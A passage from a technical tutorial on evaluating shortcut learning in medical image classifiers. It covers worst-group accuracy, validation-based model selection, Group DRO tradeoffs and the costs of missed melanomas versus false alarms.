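Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy scores, so on average it underestimates the true accuracy of the worst group. If four groups each have 56 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected minimum is about 86%. With 90 groups of this size, roughly the number in the study by Bissoto and colleagues, it would be about 79%. The bias is small when one group is much worse than the rest, because that group then has the lowest score almost every time. Developers can avoid the bias by identifying the worst group on the validation set and reporting that group's accuracy on the test set.

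When developers pick the best of many candidates by validation score, that score tends to overestimate the winner's true accuracy. Suppose they train 36 networks, all with a true accuracy of 80% on melanomas without a ruler. If the networks' errors were independent, the best of them would score about 96% on average on the 20 validation images. Networks trained on the same data share many errors, so the actual overestimate is smaller. Evaluating the chosen network on a test set not used for selection removes this bias.

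Delzer and Bender observed the inflation in their experiments, where most validation sets had two images in each minority group. They examined it most closely for P-ClArC, a method that removes the artifact's direction from a network's internal features. For each layer where they could apply the method, they selected the best network by validation score and compared its average group accuracy on the validation and test sets. The validation scores were considerably higher throughout. On the asymmetric hair-colour dataset they were also misleading, because they were highest at layer 1 while the test scores were highest at layer 6. On the simple images of squares, both scores were highest at the same layer.

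A large search makes such mistakes more likely. Thirteen layers, two classes and two ways of computing the direction already give 52 candidates. If each classified only 20% of a minority group correctly, and their errors were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got both of the group's validation images right. Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave more consistent results partly because they tried fewer settings for it.

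Wrong artifact labels also make it harder to choose a model. On the follicle images, Delzer and Bender compared the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the highest validation scores. With true labels, the top-ranked network was also the best on the test set, but with labels from SpRAy, choosing by rank was about as good as choosing at random.

A small validation set can be enough to choose between candidate models that differ greatly. In *Just Train Twice*, the settings chosen for CelebA with 993 validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 81.1% for those chosen with the full validation set. If the 993 images had the same group proportions as the training data, only about nine of them would show blond men.

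### Selecting without artifact labels

Many methods train without artifact labels, but researchers usually still use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) did so for every method it compared.

Class labels can partly replace group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models and tested different scores for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy are lost with each score, compared with the best possible stopping time.

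| Score used to stop training | Average of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy of any class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Choosing the network whose lowest class accuracy is highest did best on average, but this works only if the shortcut hurts one class much more than the other. The ruler rule is right on 80% of melanomas and 95% of benign lesions, so its lowest class accuracy is 80%. This method would therefore choose a network that is right 88% of the time in every group over the ruler rule, but not one that is right 78% of the time. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of the images in both classes, so class accuracies would not reveal the problem.

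*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes automatically splitting the validation images into subsets with different shares of minority images, then selecting the model with the highest accuracy in its worst subset. On average, a minority group's share of its class differed by 28.7 percentage points between subsets. Worst-subset accuracy is a weaker signal than accuracy on the true groups, because a network that misclassifies every minority image can still score 70% on a class if the minority makes up 30% of that class in the subset.

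### Adding and removing the artifact

Developers can test for reliance on an artifact without any minority images by adding the artifact to an image and comparing the network's two outputs. Over n images, the average change is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with artifact) − f(xᵢ)],

where f is the output for melanoma. It also helps to count how many decisions change, separately for each class. In the ruler example, developers could add a ruler to all 855 benign test images that lack one. If 10% of the decisions changed, the standard error would be 1.0 point. An error rate of 10% on the 45 benign test images with a real ruler would have a standard error of 4.5 points.

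The 2026 coloured-dot experiment by Janizek and colleagues, described at the start, followed this design. They made ten versions of each generated skin picture by rotating, shifting and cropping it slightly. They then added four purple dots at random places and measured the change in the model's log probability for the word "malignant". Giving the model four malignant and 12 benign cases as worked examples removed the effect on light skin, so an insertion test should use the same prompt and range of skin tones as the planned application. The experiment shows that the model reacted to the dots, but because the pictures contained no lesions, it doesn't show how often the dots would change a real diagnosis.

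An added object may change the network's output because it hides part of the lesion, as the added noise probably did in the study by Boland and colleagues, so the change does not prove that the network learned a shortcut. Developers should keep the artifact off the lesion and, as a control, add a neutral shape of the same size. When they remove an artifact by painting over it, the control can be to paint over an equally large area elsewhere.

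Pasted artifacts may also differ from real ones, especially if the training images contained pasted artifacts too. Photographing the same lesion with and without the artifact, as in the skin-marking study described at the start, avoids this problem. Testing with several designs of the artifact is better than testing with one, as the scale-bar experiment by Winkler and colleagues showed.

### Other sources and other artifacts

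Images from another hospital are a useful test only if the artifact is linked to the diagnosis differently there. Otherwise the shortcut still works, so developers should count the groups in the new data first. The trap sets of Bissoto and colleagues create such a difference within a single collection. A drop in accuracy can also come from a new camera or different patients, and a matched comparison helps separate these causes. Rane and colleagues did this for a network that estimates age from brain scans. They built test sets that differed from the training data in one respect, such as sex, and compared the error on each with the error on a matched control set. For the six characteristics they could test, the average difference in error was at most 0.07 years.

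The retrained network may rely on an artifact that nobody has labelled, so the search for artifacts has to be repeated. Audits that look for correlations between a feature and the network's output can raise false alarms. If most melanoma images in the audit set include a ruler, even a network that ignores rulers will give higher scores to images with one. Janizek and colleagues tested this with artificial images in which a misleading feature had opposite correlations with the class in the training and audit data. An audit based on correlations correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 18% of cases. Their method, which measures how the output responds to changes in the model's internal features, was right in 92%. It worked poorly when the feature was an object's position in the image.

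Rane and colleagues found similar false alarms in skin-cancer networks. They audited a network trained without their artificial microscope artifact, using image sets in which the artifact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe, which tests whether a simple model can read the artifact from the network's features, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artifact. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the labelled concepts together and attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. ICON also measures how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts cannot explain. A large unexplained share can mean that an artifact is missing from the list or that the network represents a concept nonlinearly.

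An audit result still needs a direct test. When ICON indicated that a network was detecting binge drinking from brain scans mainly by recognising the person's sex, Rane and colleagues retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Judging a claim of success

A reader can check a report of improved worst-group accuracy in this order:

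1. **Group counts.** Ask for the number of training, validation and test images in every group. If the smallest test group has far fewer than 140 images, the paper cannot establish its accuracy to within 5 points.
2. **Splits.** All images of a patient should be in the same set, and the test set should play no part in choosing the model. Check whether a person verified the artifact labels in the test set, and whether the validation set has the same imbalance as the training set.
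3. **Selection.** Find out which score the researchers used to choose the final model and how many candidates they compared. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, and *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) used the same number.
4. **Baselines.** Ordinary training, simple balancing and last-layer retraining should get the same tuning effort and the same selection rule as the new method. Otherwise the gain may come from the tuning.
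5. **Seeds.** Ask for the mean and spread over at least three runs with different random seeds. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, the standard deviation over three runs was 4.7 points in the study by Yang and colleagues. More runs do not reduce the error from a small test group, because every run faces the same images.
6. **Intervals.** Look for the number of correct answers in each group and an interval for the gain. For two networks tested on the same images, ask how many errors the new one corrected and how many it added.
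7. **Other measures.** Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. In the ruler example, 64% of the lesions flagged by the ruler rule are melanomas, compared with 45% for the network that is right 88% of the time in every group.
8. **Direct tests.** Ask what happens when someone adds the artifact to an image or removes it, and how the model performs on images from a source where the artifact has a different link with the class.

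## Weighing worst-group gains against average accuracy

Group DRO usually raises worst-group accuracy and lowers average accuracy. In the Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common the rare groups will be in use and how harmful each kind of error is. It also helps to know which groups lost accuracy, because some of the loss may be avoidable.

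### Where the average accuracy goes

Part of the loss in average accuracy comes from giving up a useful clue. Suppose a network in the ruler example gives each lesion a score, and the scores of melanomas and benign lesions form two bell curves of equal width. If a cut-off halfway between the curves classifies 88% of each class correctly, the curves are 2.35 standard deviations apart. The table shows the accuracy of different ways of using this score. The classifier in the first row uses a lower cut-off for images with a ruler than for images without one.

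| Classifier | Melanoma, ruler | Melanoma, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Benign, no ruler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and ruler, highest average accuracy | 92% | 34% | 82% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Lesion only, highest average accuracy | 59% | 59% | 98% | 98% | 94.4% |
| Lesion only, equal error rates | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88.0% |

Ignoring the ruler lowers average accuracy by 2.6 points. No method that ignores rulers can recover those points on data like the training set, because the ruler helps predict the diagnosis there. Moving the cut-off accounts for the other 6.4 points, and it finds many more melanomas but raises many more false alarms. Group DRO tends to both ignore the ruler and move the cut-off, because it keeps lowering the loss of whichever group is worst.

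The remaining causes damage the network itself, through too much regularization, discarded data or too much emphasis on a few images. Average group accuracy helps to detect such damage, because it gives no credit for a link between artifact and class. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, report it for Waterbirds alongside the usual measures (all in percent):

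| Method | Worst group | Average group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3 | 89.4 | 97.2 |
| Reweighting | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| Subsampling | 86.5 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.0 | 92.5 | 95.8 |

Group DRO lost 1.4 points of average accuracy but gained 3.1 points when all groups counted equally, as one would expect if it mainly stopped using the background as a clue. Subsampling lost 9.9 points of average accuracy and gained nothing on the balanced measure. Seo and Han attribute this loss mainly to the 95% of training images that subsampling drops. Reweighting, which keeps all the images, had an average accuracy 7.8 points higher than subsampling. On a set of satellite images, Group DRO scored slightly below ordinary training on all three measures.

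Average group accuracy does not show how much of a change comes from the cut-off. To measure this, Seo and Han multiplied each class's scores by a constant, chosen on validation images with group labels, without retraining the network. On CelebA, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 34.5% to 82.8%, most of the way to Group DRO's 88.4%. It helped much less on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.6%, compared with 88.0% for Group DRO. About 200 validation images were enough to reach 79.2% on CelebA, but the result then varied by about 10 points between runs.

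Developers can also change one part of the training at a time to see how each change affects average accuracy. In the regularization experiments described earlier, strong weight decay alone lowered ordinary training's average accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.6 points. Switching to Group DRO then raised it by 0.9 points, and adding the group adjustment lowered it by 2.9, so most of the loss came from the adjustment's extra emphasis on small groups. On CelebA, nearly all of the loss came from switching to Group DRO.

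Wrong class labels can exaggerate how much average accuracy Group DRO loses. Three landbird species in Waterbirds are labeled as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Ordinary training might also benefit from the correction, so the gap between the methods may have changed less.

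Removing a misleading feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features fully determine the answer. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a linear model. The correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the misleading feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives no information about z₂. Training selects the smallest weights that fit the example. Without s, the model learns 2z₁ and gives z₂ no weight, so it is wrong whenever z₂ is nonzero. With s, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂ and is nearly perfect if α is close to 2. If α is −2, using s increases the error.

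Removing a spurious feature can affect groups differently. In Khani and Liang's experiments with neural networks, it lowered average accuracy, but the change ranged from a gain of 30% in some groups to a loss of 7% in others. They also prove that balancing the data does not guarantee an improvement. With extra unlabelled data, however, they were able to remove the feature and keep a similar average accuracy.

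### The break-even share

On Waterbirds, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training images. Assume that it is the worst group for both methods and that the other groups keep their relative proportions. Let p₀ be its share of the training data, D the loss in average accuracy and G the gain in the smallest group. The other groups then lose an average of

L = (D + p₀G) / (1 − p₀).

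If the smallest group has a share p in use, Group DRO is more accurate overall when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. The break-even share is therefore

p* = L / (L + G) = (D + p₀G) / (D + G).

With D = 3.5, G = 27.7 and p₀ = 0.012, the other groups lose 3.9 points and the break-even share is about 12%. Waterbirds on land would have to be about ten times as common in use as in training for Group DRO to make fewer errors. The formula holds only if the average weights the groups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues' average does.

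The next table applies it to other results. Differences are in percentage points from ordinary training in the same study.

| Dataset and method | Loss in average accuracy | Gain in worst group | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 3.5 | 27.7 | 12% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO (Jo and colleagues) | 4.6 | 28.0 | 15% |
| Waterbirds, last-layer retraining (Jo and colleagues) | 0.3 | 27.6 | 2% |
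| CelebA, Group DRO (Jo and colleagues) | 2.3 | 41.6 | 6% |
| CelebA, last-layer retraining (Jo and colleagues) | 4.3 | 33.0 | 12% |

The best method by this measure differs between the datasets. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining had almost the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO and lost much less average accuracy, although its loss of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from chance. On CelebA, Group DRO did better on both worst-group and average accuracy.

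The formula can also show whether a single change in training is worthwhile. On Waterbirds, the group adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.9. The adjustment's break-even share is 34%, compared with 4% for switching from standard training to Group DRO without the adjustment. A developer who expects waterbirds on land to make up 10% of images would therefore do better with Group DRO without the adjustment.

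The assumptions matter too. If another group is the worst under Group DRO, the smallest group has gained more than G and the break-even share is lower. The other groups may also change their proportions. If the link between bird and background disappeared, waterbirds on land would make up about 12% of all images, but landbirds on water would rise from 4% to 38%. Ordinary training probably does poorly on those as well, so Group DRO would be likely to win. With measured accuracies for every group, developers can avoid these assumptions by calculating

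Σ_g q_g (b_g − a_g),

where q_g is the group's expected share in use, and a_g and b_g are its accuracies before and after retraining. Retraining increases overall accuracy if the sum is positive.

### Missed melanomas and false alarms

Accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. In the ruler example, the rule "ruler means melanoma" misses 200 melanomas and raises 450 false alarms. The network that is right 88% of the time in every group misses 120 and raises 1,080.

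If one missed melanoma is as bad as k false alarms, the network is better when 120k + 1,080 < 200k + 450, or k > 7.9. A false alarm typically leads to an unnecessary examination or biopsy, while a miss can leave a cancer untreated, so a value above 8 is plausible. The network can then be the better choice even at a clinic with the same mix of patients as the training data.

This comparison is still unfair to classifiers that use the ruler, because they can change their cut-off too. If the output is a well-calibrated probability, flagging every lesion whose probability of melanoma exceeds 1/(1 + k) minimizes the expected loss. For k = 9, the cut-off is 10%. The next table applies this rule to a network that uses both the lesion and the ruler, with the same bell curves as before. It shows errors among 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a melanoma, and gives the loss in units of one false alarm.

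| Clinic | Network | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Cost at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers as in the training data | Lesion and ruler | 68 | 508 | 1,120 |
| No rulers | Lesion and ruler | 304 | 297 | 3,033 |
| A ruler in every image | Lesion and ruler | 9 | 4,517 | 4,598 |
| Any of these | Lesion only | 120 | 1,080 | 2,160 |

Using the ruler almost halves the network's loss at the first clinic, where the ruler's link with melanoma stays the same, but makes the network much worse at the other two. If patients come from a mix of clinics like the first and clinics without rulers, ignoring the ruler gives a lower average loss once more than 54% of patients come from clinics without rulers.

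Choosing a cut-off by worst-group accuracy alone can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a missed melanoma is as bad as 30 false alarms. The best cut-off for the lesion-only network then gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. Compared with the old cut-off, this lowers worst-group accuracy from 88% to 75%, but it also reduces the total harm, counted in false alarms, from 4,680 to about 3,660. Using the lowest sensitivity in any group instead of accuracy would not solve the problem because, as Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, a classifier that gives everyone a positive result has perfect sensitivity in every group.

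The AUC can hide differences between groups because it does not depend on a cut-off. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) note in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* that two groups can have similar AUCs even when, at a shared cut-off, one has more missed diagnoses and the other more false alarms. They studied groups defined by age, race and sex, not by artifacts. In each training batch, their method finds the group of sick patients with the lowest average predicted probability of disease and the group of healthy patients with the highest. It adds a penalty when these groups' scores overlap with those of the opposite class.

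They measured the gap between groups by

1 − ½ (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false alarm rate / highest false alarm rate),

which is zero when all groups have the same rates. The table gives the gap, averaged over age, race and sex, and the change in overall AUC.

| Method | Gap, eye scans | AUC change, eye scans | Gap, chest X-rays | AUC change, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
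| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Group DRO lowered AUC only slightly on both datasets. The new penalty reduced the gap further and lowered AUC by about the same amount, although the averaged gaps have standard errors of up to 0.05. Kurian and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximized sensitivity plus specificity on the validation set. This choice implies that k, the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed case, equals the number of healthy patients per sick patient. For the eye scans, 52% of which show glaucoma, a missed case therefore counts about as much as a false alarm. A clinic that considers a miss much worse would need a different cut-off, which could also change the gaps.

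### Unknown and known deployment mixes

The case for putting robustness first is strongest when nobody knows how common each group will be, because worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture of the groups. Jo and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations usually assumes no reliable knowledge of the mixture. Fairness to patients is another argument for robustness. The errors of a classifier that relies on rulers fall mainly on people whose melanoma happened to be photographed without one, and a high average accuracy does not help them.

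The opposing view is that this guarantee can sacrifice a lot of average accuracy to protect against mixtures that will never occur, such as a clinic where every patient has a melanoma and nobody uses rulers. A hospital can often count rulers in its own recent images, estimate the group shares from confirmed diagnoses, and choose the classifier with the lowest expected loss. If the artifact keeps its link with the diagnosis, this may well be the ordinary classifier. Bissoto and colleagues found that Group DRO scored lower when the artifact correlations in the test data matched those in training. However, a change in how the hospital takes photographs can make the estimate wrong without anyone noticing.

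Assuming a range of plausible group mixtures is often more realistic than assuming a single mixture or no knowledge at all. The method of Jo and colleagues can set a limit ρ on how far the group shares move from those in training, although they set no limit in their experiments. Developers can do the same calculation by hand. If waterbirds on land will never exceed 5% of images and the other groups keep their relative proportions, ordinary training is more accurate throughout the range. At 5%, accuracy is about 95.7% with ordinary training and 93.4% with Group DRO.

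### The levelling-down objection

Methods that try to equalize error rates across groups can do so by raising the error rates of the better-off groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers first reclassify some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More cancers among white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

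Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that maximizing accuracy while requiring equal rates across groups raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. This happens because changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions.

Zietlow and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA with a penalty for unequal sensitivity between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap shrank, but accuracy fell even in the worst group. They argue that a large network already incurs almost no penalty on the training images because it classifies nearly all of them correctly. The gap on new images can still shrink if the network becomes worse for everyone.

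The levelling-down objection applies less directly to Group DRO, because making other groups worse does not improve its objective, the worst group's loss. Zietlow and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy as a safeguard against levelling down. But the objective does not protect the other groups either, since a model with a loss of 0.4 in every group scores the same as one with 0.4 in one group and 0.1 in the rest. Some of the harm to larger groups can therefore be unnecessary. In the Waterbirds results of Jo and colleagues, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% with an average of 92.7%, while last-layer retraining reached 90.2% with an average of 97.0%, so almost all of Group DRO's loss in average accuracy was unnecessary for its worst-group result.

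Developers can check whether retraining made any group worse off by comparing every group's sensitivity and specificity before and after. The table from Kurian and colleagues reports only the gap between groups and the overall AUC, which are not enough to tell.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal rates. A clinic might require a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group and then choose the qualifying classifier with the lowest expected cost. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) also consider a minimum sensitivity more clinically relevant than equal sensitivity. They point out that a classifier can trivially achieve equal sensitivity by giving everyone the same answer, and that enforcing equal sensitivity often lowers performance for every group. Their method trains several classifiers on different parts of the data, enforces the minimum for each on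 held-out images, and takes a majority vote.

A floor is hard to verify in a small group. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, a classifier that should reach a sensitivity of k₀ on n test cases needs a sensitivity on m validation cases of at least

k₀ + z √(k₀(1 − k₀)(1/m + 1/n)),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The ruler example has 20 melanomas without a ruler in each of the two sets. For a floor of 70%, the classifier would have to recognise 19 of the 20 validation cases. For a floor of 80%, the formula gives more than 100%, so the clinic would need more images before it could rely on that floor.
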